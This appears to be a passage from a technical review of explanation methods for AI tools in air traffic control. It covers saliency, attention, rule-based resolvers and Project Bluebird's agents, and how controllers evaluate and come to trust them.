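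To make the map, the program takes the highest of the three Q-values and calculates its gradient with respect to each input:

saliency of an input = change in the highest Q-value ÷ tiny change in that input

A bar chart then compares the six results. In a sample flight, the bars for the zone's coordinates were highest between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed the zone. From step 200, the distance to the target dominated. Mehmeti and colleagues take this as evidence that the network first prioritized avoiding the zone and then reaching the target.

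The gradient doesn't show that the network learned to respond to the zone's position, because the zone's centre is at (20, 20) throughout and two of the six inputs therefore never change. Suppose one unit in the network multiplies the zone's first coordinate by 0.3, which always adds 6 to the unit's total. Another network could leave out the coordinate and add a constant 6 instead. The two networks would steer the aircraft identically on every training flight, but the coordinate could have a large saliency in the first and would have none in the second. The network may have learned only to keep the aircraft away from the middle of the grid. The researchers could check by moving the zone 10 miles to one side and seeing which area the aircraft avoids.

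This kind of saliency also doesn't explain the choice between actions. Suppose the Q-values are 50 for turning left, 48 for going straight on and 45 for turning right, and being a mile closer to the target would raise all three by 10. Distance would get a long bar even though it didn't affect which way the aircraft turned. A controller who asks "why left?" needs to know what made left score 2 points higher than straight on.

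The length of a bar can also depend on the units of the inputs. In the earlier example, aircraft A turns 20 degrees when it is 60 miles from the crossing point. One more degree of turn would add about 0.5 miles to the CPA, and one more mile of distance would add about 0.17, so the turn looks three times as important. If the program measured distance in tens of miles, its value would be 1.7 and distance would look more important than the turn. Mehmeti and colleagues normalise the gradients for display, but don't say whether they first put the inputs on a common scale.

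They present the map as a preliminary step and plan to try more realistic traffic and other kinds of explanation. Even if a bar chart of this sort were perfectly valid, a controller would learn from it only that heading or distance mattered, which the controller already knew.

LIME and SHAP, the methods ARTIMATION used in its delay-prediction tool, also score inputs. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, whose weights are the scores. SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction for a case and a typical prediction, and divides it among the inputs. If a model predicts a 30-minute delay for a flight and its average prediction is 10 minutes, SHAP might attribute 12 of the extra 20 minutes to the weather and 8 to the late arrival of the previous flight.

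Such a breakdown could help a traffic planner see what is driving a forecast. But both methods can involve running the model on combinations of inputs that never occur in real traffic, and its output for those may mean little. They also score how much each input raised or lowered a prediction, so they would need some adapting to explain why a resolver preferred one manoeuvre to another.

### Attention: which aircraft the model weighs most

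Controllers think about aircraft more than coordinates, so a score for each nearby aircraft should be more useful to them. The TAPAS conflict-resolver team planned to display such scores. *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation* (Chai, Yoon and Lee, 2025) calculated them for traffic approaching Incheon airport in South Korea. Its model, trained on four months of surveillance data from early 2023, predicts how aircraft will move but doesn't give advice.

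The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. To predict the path of one aircraft, it does the following:

1. From each aircraft's recent track, it calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the chosen aircraft's query with every aircraft's key by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the products.
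3. It scales these totals and converts them into shares that add up to 1. These shares are the attention scores.
4. It averages the values, giving each aircraft's value a weight equal to its score, and uses the result in its prediction.

Chai and colleagues illustrate this with five minutes of traffic on 14 March 2023. Aircraft AC3 was following AC2 towards the runway, and AC2 had a high score at first. Then a controller gave AC8 a more direct route, which put it ahead of AC3 in the landing order, and AC8's score rose sharply. When AC4 later left the stream of arrivals, its score fell to the lowest of all. This ranking makes sense, and a display that highlighted AC8 when its score rose would have drawn a controller's eye to a relevant aircraft.

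But an aircraft with a high score may have little effect on the prediction, because the fourth step also depends on the values. Suppose AC8 has a score of 0.67, AC2 has 0.24 and AC3 itself has 0.09. For simplicity, suppose also that each value is a single number: 0.1 for AC8, 3 for AC2 and 1 for AC3. AC8 then contributes 0.067 to the result and AC2 contributes 0.72, more than ten times as much, although AC2's score is only about a third of AC8's. The scores also always add up to 1, so they show how attention is divided among the aircraft but not whether any of them matters much.

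Even if AC8 changes the prediction, it may not be the reason for what AC3 does. If a storm leads the controller to turn both aircraft, AC8's turn helps to predict AC3's, but the storm caused both. The model has no information about the weather, so it can't distinguish this case from one in which AC8's turn caused AC3's.

Researchers could delete AC8 from the input and see whether the predicted path of AC3 changes. This would show whether the model relied on AC8, but not whether the controller did. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that how to interpret the scores "remains an open question" and leave experiments with controllers for later.

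### Stored facts and rules in AISA

AISA, a SESAR project that ended in 2022, used a knowledge graph to store much of what a controller has to keep track of. The graph was a network of linked facts, such as which level an aircraft is cleared to and where it will leave the sector. A reasoning program then applied written rules to these facts. According to CORDIS, the project automated 46 of the 57 controller tasks it had selected, mostly monitoring, and the system took about five seconds to process one traffic situation.

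*Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness* (Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues, 2022) describes several of the rules. One checks whether a climbing aircraft will reach the level at which it has to leave the sector. An aircraft with 2,000 feet to climb and 20 miles to go at 480 knots has two and a half minutes, so it needs to climb at 800 feet a minute. If it is climbing at only 600, the system reports that the aircraft won't reach the level in time. The rule and these numbers are a complete and valid explanation of the warning because they produced it.

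AISA's conflict warnings, however, relied on a machine-learning module trained on past traffic to predict how close each pair of aircraft would come. The graph could store a prediction of 4 miles, but not why the module predicted 4 miles rather than 6.

Twenty licensed controllers worked with simulated traffic at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic provider. The researchers built in irregularities, such as pilots who didn't follow an instruction the first time. They then picked 20 of the 80 main exercises at random and counted what the controllers and the system had missed:

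| Task | Cases | Missed by controllers | Missed by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| React when an aircraft doesn't follow its clearance | 458 | 18 | 0 |
| Transfer aircraft to the next sector on time | 307 | 4 | 0 |
| Mark an aircraft as taken over after its first call | 533 | 4 | 0 |
| Keep aircraft out of restricted airspace | 120 | 1 | 0 |
| Detect conflicts | 78 | 16 | 10 |

All ten of the system's misses came from the machine-learning module. The rules, which were easy to explain, missed nothing.

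However, the two columns measure slightly different things. Samardžić and colleagues counted a conflict as missed by the controller if the simulator's short-term alert went off, two minutes before the loss of separation. They counted it as missed by the system if the system didn't recognise it or predicted too much separation. For most tasks, the controller had to act on the traffic, while the system only had to produce a message. The controllers were also working alone on an unfamiliar simulator that lacked some of their usual alerts. The table also leaves out false alarms, which matter a great deal to someone who has to respond to them. CORDIS gives the conflict module's accuracy as 70%, but the module detected 87% of conflicts here. False alarms might explain the gap.

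Controllers also tried working with the system's help, given as recorded spoken messages. According to CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, they generally disliked this because they expect only pilots to talk to them, and some found the messages too early. Controllers also judged their own awareness of the traffic more critically when they knew what the system was aware of, which could help them find gaps in it or just make them doubt themselves. SESAR JU concluded that a lot of work remained before the controllers' awareness and the system's could be combined successfully.

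AISA's graph could also be used to check other tools. Radišić, the project's coordinator, told CORDIS that if a tool reports a conflict, the graph can show that there may not be one. TAPAS had no such check. Such a check helps only if the graph holds facts that the other tool lacks or has wrong.

### AWARE's record of rejected manoeuvres

AISA monitored traffic but didn't propose solutions to conflicts. Its successor, AWARE, began in June 2024 and added a resolver. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes the resolver in detail. AWARE presents its assistant as AI, but the resolver uses no AI techniques.

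The resolver tries a fixed list of manoeuvres on both aircraft, including changes of level and direct routes to a later waypoint. It calculates each manoeuvre for three start times (immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds) and accepts it only if all three versions are free of conflicts. Written rules then rank the accepted manoeuvres by safety first and efficiency second, with preference for those that don't need a second instruction to return the aircraft to its route.

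Pérez-Castán and colleagues give an example based on Swiss traffic, altered to create a conflict. One aircraft is cruising at 37,000 feet. Another is descending to that level from 39,000, and they will pass about 1.5 miles apart in two minutes. A third aircraft is cruising between them at 38,000 feet. The resolver recorded these results:

| Manoeuvre | Result |
|---|---|
| Cruising aircraft flies direct to its second waypoint | Valid, ranked first |
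| Cruising aircraft flies direct to its third waypoint | Valid, ranked second |
| Cruising aircraft climbs 1,000 or 2,000 feet | Conflict with the third aircraft |
| Descending aircraft flies direct to either waypoint | Conflict with the third aircraft |
| Descending aircraft goes down 1,000 feet or levels off | Conflict with the third aircraft |
| Descending aircraft goes down 2,000 feet | Conflict with the cruising aircraft |

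The second waypoint ranked above the third because flying there changes the route less. None of the displays in TAPAS, ARTIMATION or MAHALO showed as directly why one option was preferred to another. A controller who would rather stop the descent at 38,000 feet can see from this record that the level is occupied. The resolver also records how long its advice remains valid and whether another controller has to agree to it. Here the next sector would have to agree to the direct route, which would be hard to arrange in two minutes.

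AWARE's researchers showed the tool to controllers in Malmö in November 2025 and then interviewed nine controllers from providers in several countries. The advised manoeuvre appeared in a small window beside the aircraft, and the controller could accept or cancel it with a click. Pérez-Castán and colleagues say the controllers could examine how the tool worked, but don't say whether the window showed the rejected manoeuvres, so it is unclear how far the controllers' comments apply to the explanations.

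In the interviews, controllers said they wanted explanations early, while they still had time to assess the advice. They would ask, for example, why the tool had chosen a change of level instead of a turn, and whether the solution would create another conflict. Many wanted several solutions to choose from when they weren't busy. Under heavy workload, some would accept a single solution if they trusted the system.

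The controllers also found many differences between the tool's advice and their own practice. They usually consider turns, direct routes and speed changes before changes of level, but the tool couldn't propose headings or speeds. It also didn't account for local agreements between sectors, some of them unwritten. In one example they gave, the tool's advice would make two aircraft cross 7 miles apart. This meets the separation minimum, but it could add to controllers' work where they normally avoid such crossings, because they would feel they had to keep watching the pair.

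MUFASA's researchers had identified this problem, and a valid explanation doesn't solve it. Air traffic experts had helped write the ranking rules, but practice varies so much between centres that Pérez-Castán and colleagues conclude that no single set of rules will suit everyone.

Their evidence consists of comments, with no figures for how often controllers accepted the advice or how well they understood it. Later results may provide these figures. *AWARE Open Day Held at Tern Systems Headquarters in Iceland* (Tomašković, 2026), written for the University of Zagreb, lists simulations with controllers among the work the project presented in June 2026, but gives no findings.

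AWARE also aims to infer what the controller is doing from eye movements and workstation use, according to CORDIS's *Achieving Human-Machine Collaboration with Artificial Situational Awareness*. The system could then help with that task or take over a different one. Baumgartner writes in *How to participate actively in ATM Research in Europe*, an article for the international controllers' federation, that this should let controllers keep their skills and stop them from drifting into a supervisory role. Many of TAPAS's controllers had feared ending up in that role.

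Such tracking might also help time explanations. If a controller hadn't looked at one of the two aircraft in a conflict, the system could point it out, and it could leave out the details if the controller was already dealing with the pair. But eye movements show only where the controller has looked, so the system would still have to guess whether they had understood the conflict.

### Reasons written by a language model

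A language model can write its reasons in ordinary sentences, and a controller could ask it follow-up questions. Andriuškevičius and Sun (2024), among others, have built language-model agents that control aircraft in a simulator and explain their actions in writing.

A language model writes its text piece by piece, calculating each piece from the text so far. If it writes the clearance first and the reason afterwards, the written reason can't have influenced the clearance. If it writes the reason first, the reason can influence the clearance, but other things in the input may still have determined which clearance it wrote.

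A controller can check the facts in an explanation, but not whether those facts determined the advice. Suppose an agent turns aircraft A 20 degrees to pass behind aircraft B, and explains that A is slower. Both are flying at 480 knots, so the controller can see that this is false. Now suppose it explains that passing behind ends the encounter sooner. This is true, by about five minutes, but the agent may have turned A for an unrelated reason, such as A being first in the list of aircraft it received.

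Researchers can test this by changing the order of the list but not the traffic. If the agent now turns B and gives an equally sensible reason, both explanations left out something that mattered. Researchers would need to run each version many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. They could also run a counterfactual test by changing a fact that the explanation relies on.

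A language model could instead put another system's reasons into words. For example, it could turn AWARE's table into "Direct to the second waypoint, because 38,000 feet is occupied". The resolver would still choose the manoeuvre, and developers could check each sentence against the record. But the model might leave out something important, such as the need for the next sector's agreement, and the controller would have to find time to read the sentence.

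## Project Bluebird: showing controllers the relevant aircraft and the plan (2025 to 2026)

Project Bluebird's researchers tried explanations simpler than saliency scores or written reasons. On a simulated radar screen, they circled the aircraft that limited what a chosen flight could do and, for one of their systems, drew the route it planned for that flight. The circles helped controllers find flaws in how the systems worked. But controllers still didn't trust a system that fell short of their own standards for controlling traffic.

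Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. The team has more than 40 experts, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird*. The project's agents control all the traffic in a simulated sector instead of advising on single conflicts. Karp and Iannotta, who interviewed the researchers for the magazine *Aerospace America*, report that the plan was to see how close an agent could come to working as an independent controller, and then step back to nearer-term uses such as advising people. They also describe an experiment planned for 2026, in which an agent would receive live data and direct copies of the real aircraft in the project's digital twin. The researchers would then compare its work with that of the controllers on duty. No results appear to have come out yet.

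### Neither agent learned its job

The controllers watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts and studying training material. Carvell and colleagues describe a decision tree that applies one set of rules to keep aircraft apart and another to shorten their routes and reduce the time they spend below cruising level. People wrote Hawk's tree, whereas a program built the trees in TAPAS by imitating a neural network.

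Falcon represents each flight's plan as a series of waypoints with a level for each, and improves the plans with an evolutionary method called CMA-ES. CMA-ES makes a batch of random variations on its current best guess, scores them, and moves the guess towards those that scored well. It also adjusts how widely it varies the next batch. Like ARTIMATION's genetic algorithm, it searches for a solution for the current traffic and doesn't learn from past traffic.

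*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* reports that Bluebird has trained an agent by reinforcement learning, but the studies with controllers and instructors described below used Hawk and Falcon instead.

These studies are still useful for learned systems, because any system that issues clearances could use the same displays. If controllers can read the circles quickly, they can presumably do so whatever kind of program chose the aircraft. But with a learned system there wouldn't be the same assurance that the circles are right. Hawk's circles come from the risks its rules address. With a neural network, somebody would first have to work out which aircraft affected the decision, and the circles would be only as accurate as that analysis.

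### Circles and lines

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* defines relevant aircraft as those that materially constrain the chosen flight's safe and efficient plan. The researchers chose to show these aircraft and the agent's plan after talking to controllers, who already think in those terms. Both agents' displays also had a scrolling list of recent clearances in the top right corner.

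The paper treats the circles as showing how an agent decides and the plan as showing why, but the labels could as easily be swapped. A circle around aircraft B gives at least part of the reason for turning aircraft A, while a line along A's route mostly shows the controller what will happen next. Neither the circle nor the line explains why A should turn 20 degrees rather than 15.

Hawk counts an aircraft as relevant if it poses a risk of losing separation with the chosen flight. Hawk has no plan to display, because it works out only the next clearance. Controllers have to judge from the list of past clearances whether they form a sensible plan.

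Falcon's method takes more steps:

1. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon looks for the most efficient plan for it and identifies the aircraft relevant to that plan.
2. It then adds the aircraft that are relevant to those aircraft, and so on.
3. It optimises the plans of the whole group together and displays them.

Suppose A's most efficient route conflicts with B. If C limits where B can go, and D limits where C can go, Falcon will treat all three as relevant to A. A controller who sees a circle around D may be puzzled, because D might be 80 miles away and never come near A. The circle is accurate because Falcon did take D into account, but A might have had the same route without D. Researchers could find out by removing D and running Falcon again.

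### What controllers said while they watched

The researchers asked controllers to think aloud as they watched each agent control a simulated sector. They wanted to know whether the agents picked out the right aircraft, whether their clearances made sense given those aircraft, and how this affected trust.

The clearest success for the circles came when Hawk was too cautious. Hawk had marked an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because a faster aircraft was behind it. The controllers saw that the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and said TomJet had never really been relevant.

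An aircraft flying 12 knots faster than the one ahead gains one mile every five minutes. The paper doesn't give the starting gap. If it was 10 miles, the faster aircraft would take 25 minutes to close to the 5-mile minimum. In that time, an aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 200 miles, so both would probably have left the sector. If the gap was only 6 miles, the faster aircraft would reach the minimum in five minutes, and Hawk's clearance would look more reasonable. From the circle, the controllers could tell that Hawk was giving too much weight to slow catch-ups, which a developer can fix. Without it, they would have seen an unnecessary clearance and had to guess the cause.

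Keane and colleagues' assurance case relies on experts making this sort of judgement. That worked here partly because the circle reflected a risk that Hawk's rules had identified. The error was also easy to spot because the circle drew attention to an aircraft that didn't matter. Omitting a relevant aircraft would be more dangerous, and the controller would have to notice that a circle was missing.

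The circles marking relevant aircraft could suggest why Hawk gave a clearance, but they were less help in explaining why it didn't give one. The controllers couldn't understand why it kept an aircraft called AKK8 on headings when a competent controller would have let it go back to navigating for itself. They called this "over controlling".

Falcon's complete plans had the opposite problem. The controllers liked seeing what the agent intended for every flight, but one said it was "a lot to interpret" and that both agents had pluses and minuses. It's unclear whether the plans were too much to read or Falcon's behaviour was harder to follow. Falcon differed from Hawk in both respects, so separating the two would require testing Falcon with and without its plans. The researchers say that more complex agents need displays better suited to them. For Falcon's joint optimisation, they refer to a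 separate paper, *Towards Transparent AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, which Mohamed and colleagues presented at the AIAA SciTech forum in 2026.

Trust fell when the controllers saw an agent repeat a mistake. One described becoming "a lot more negative" when an agent didn't act early on a pair of aircraft, and more so when it happened again. The researchers conclude that a safe, transparent agent can still fail to earn trust if it doesn't control traffic to controllers' standards.

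The short paper describes its findings as preliminary. It doesn't say how many controllers took part, so a remark from one person may or may not reflect what the others thought. It reports no ratings and no comparison with a screen that lacked the circles and plans. The controllers were also watching the traffic without being responsible for it, so they had time to discuss a catch-up of 12 knots that they might not have looked at while managing a full sector.

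### Marking the agents like trainees

In MAHALO, controllers' standards were often a matter of taste. Carvell and colleagues applied such standards more formally by putting the agents through the examinations that NATS gives its trainees.

New trainees at NATS take a five-month basic course with about 30 simulator exercises, set in a fictional sector called Medway, and then sit examinations on exercises they haven't seen. The researchers copied the practice and examination exercises into the digital twin and checked that copying them hadn't changed the conflicts. They let the agents' developers use the practice exercises but kept the examinations hidden. When the researchers replayed trainees' clearances in the twin, the aircraft ended up, on average, within about a quarter of a mile of where the college's simulators had put them.

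Each agent controlled three 30-minute examinations while an instructor watched. The instructor graded four areas on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and wrote down the evidence for each grade:

- safety
- controlling, which covers techniques such as turning aircraft and timing climbs
- planning
- coordination, which mainly means delivering each aircraft to the next sector as agreed

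The examination normally also covers radio communication and human factors, but the researchers left these out. A separate assessor then read the reports and judged each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass, and there is no fixed pass mark.

The results mean little if instructors disagree about what good controlling looks like. To check their agreement, the researchers replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors grade each. They report an average rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean that instructors always put the runs in the same order and 0 that their orders were unrelated. They also report a second measure of agreement, a Kendall's W of 0.64, but it adds little because with seven raters it implies an average correlation of about 0.58 ((7 × 0.64 − 1) ÷ 6).

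The instructors' grades agreed far more than randomly shuffled grades did, and the researchers describe the agreement as strong. With a correlation of 0.59, two instructors could still differ considerably over a particular run. More usefully, instructors agreed as closely about the agents as about the trainees, so they apparently had no special difficulty applying human standards to a machine.

The table shows whether the assessor found each agent satisfactory in each area:

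| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both agents therefore failed, and Hawk failed twice. Falcon did well in coordination because its developers had required every plan to meet the agreed exit. Hawk scored better than Falcon for controlling in the individual runs. Carvell and colleagues attribute this to Hawk's rules, which came from experts and so produced techniques the instructors recognised. In January, Hawk missed three exit levels across two examinations. Its developers revised the rules, and in August every aircraft left at the right level. They also changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and the assessor noticed the difference in its planning.

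Falcon may be more capable than its grades indicate. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS says the researchers had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the examination, and that this hurt its long-term planning. He attributes this to processing power rather than the agent's method. He doesn't name the agent, but it is more likely Falcon than Hawk, which never planned far ahead.

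The safety grades are the most relevant to explanation. Falcon didn't lose separation in any of its examinations, but it failed because it hadn't ensured separation in several situations. Hawk also kept the aircraft apart throughout, but its report mentions one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. Both agents fell short of the instructors' fail-safe method.

A display of the predicted distance between two aircraft would not have revealed this, because the distance could be adequate as long as the agent issued its next clearance on time. To apply the fail-safe standard, a controller needs to know what would happen if the agent never issued that clearance, and neither the circles nor the planned route shows that directly.

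The examinations did not test the displays, so they can't show whether circles or plans help anyone judge an agent. But they suggest a way to decide which advice is unsuitable, which was hard to do in MAHALO. Instructors can identify poor clearances before another controller sees them. And because NATS teaches every trainee the fail-safe method, a clearance that breaks it is a fault, not just a departure from one controller's habits.

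### Replaying a decision

Kent and colleagues are developing another rule-based agent for Bluebird, called Mallard, which checks its plans against something close to the fail-safe standard. Mallard is for airspace where aircraft follow fixed, GPS-guided lanes. It works like this:

1. It makes an efficient plan for each flight and simulates the sector for up to an hour ahead. It repeats the simulation with different winds, slow responses from pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact.
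2. It takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by the two aircraft's headings, speeds, and climbs or descents.
3. It tries the first strategy on a ranked list for that class of conflict, and simulates the whole sector again.
4. If another conflict remains or appears, it tries to resolve that too. It can apply up to three strategies in a row before it has to go back and try a different one.
5. It stops at the first plan that keeps all the aircraft apart.

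Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other in the same lane at the same level. The first strategy moves each to a parallel lane on its left, 3.5 miles from the centre, so that they pass 7 miles apart. Each aircraft should stay within a mile of its lane, so they should remain at least 5 miles apart. If this leads to a conflict with a third aircraft that Mallard can't resolve, Mallard goes back and tries a descent instead.

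Kent and colleagues have built a prototype display that replays these decisions. A controller can move back and forth along a timeline and see each conflict, how Mallard classified it, which strategy it chose and how the plans changed. They intend this for training and for reviewing a session afterwards. For live work, they propose showing only the planned routes, the points where Mallard will issue clearances, the clearances ready to issue, and any conflict alerts with suggested solutions, with the replay available on request.

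ARTIMATION's researchers recommended this same division between training and live traffic. Mallard suits it better than most resolvers because the replay records what the program actually did. But Mallard chooses the first strategy on its list that works, which may not be the best one available. To understand why it chose a descent, a trainee would need to see that it had tried the parallel lanes first and why they failed. Kent and colleagues say the replay shows the strategy Mallard selected, but they don't mention the ones it rejected. AWARE's resolver keeps a record of the strategies it rejects.

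Working controllers and instructors who went through Mallard's logic with the researchers said it broadly matched their own reasoning, and suggested changes to the ranking. The researchers haven't yet tested either display with controllers, and have tried Mallard on only a few of the trainee exercises.

### How controllers come to trust a tool

Controllers already rely on tools that make mistakes. To study how, Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed two British operations rooms and training sessions, and talked to 12 controllers for about an hour each. They found that controllers learn where a tool is dependable and where it isn't, rather than simply trusting or distrusting it. Procter and Rouncefield call the boundaries between these areas "trust contours".

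One controller said at least half of the potential conflicts a tool flagged "were never conflicts", and the skill lay in weeding those out. Another thought a tool was right 90% of the time and knew from experience when to be careful. Controllers pass this knowledge on within their watches, the regular groups they work in, by showing each other tips and shortcuts, and different watches can end up using the same tool differently.

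Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, list several things besides experience that controllers draw on when they doubt a tool. Controllers use what they know about how it works, compare it with their other tools, and are trained never to rely on tools alone. Valle and colleagues reached a similar view in TAPAS, that trust grows with continued use of a tool that works.

A tool may then not need to be perfect or explain every output, as long as controllers can learn its weaknesses. The history of conflict alerts supports this. In Procter's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (Stuff, 2026), a controller recalls that everyone was nervous when the alerts were introduced but soon gained confidence and learned the few situations in which the alerts were wrong. Another controller liked the idea of an agent that makes suggestions, "if it can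 demonstrate to me why that's a good idea".

Explanations can speed up this kind of learning. The controllers who saw the circle around TomJet learned in one sitting that Hawk gives too much weight to slow catch-ups. Without the circle, they might have needed many examples to learn this.

The argument is weakest on rare failures. A resolver that gives a controller 3,000 sound advisories in a row could still have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, because a resolver with that rate has about a 5% chance of giving 3,000 advisories without a mistake. Karp and Iannotta report that British controllers handle up to 8,000 aircraft a day. At one advisory per aircraft, that failure rate would mean about eight failures on the busiest days.

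Controllers are much more likely to know about a rare failure if they share their experience. If the resolver fails once in 10,000 advisories, a controller who has seen 3,000 has about a 26% chance of having met a failure. According to Procter's article, a watch has about 15 controllers. If each has seen 3,000 different advisories, the chance that at least one of them has met a failure is about 99%. This assumes that failures happen independently and that the controller recognises them. But a fault that occurs only in unusual weather, or with a new type of aircraft, might not appear for years and then appear several times in an afternoon.

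Controllers can also learn how reliable conflict alerts are more easily than they can for advisories. If an alert is spurious, the controller can see the two aircraft pass safely apart. A poor advisory can still turn out well, as Falcon's examinations showed. A controller who went only by results would have seen no loss of separation and concluded that Falcon was safe. The instructors noticed the problem because they judged each clearance by the fail-safe standard rather than by its outcome. By applying professional standards, controllers can catch some faults that experience alone would miss, provided they have time.

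Controllers' knowledge of a tool can also go out of date. Someone who learned how Hawk behaved in January 2025 would have expected it to miss exit levels, but by August it no longer did. With a rule-based agent, developers can at least tell controllers which rules they changed. If they retrain a neural network, its behaviour may change in situations that nobody thought to check.

Training could make up for some of this. Developers could look for failures by running an agent in the digital twin, where it can work through far more traffic than any controller will ever see. Instructors could then show those failures to controllers in the simulator. Controllers would gain experience of faults they might otherwise never meet, but only those the developers had found.
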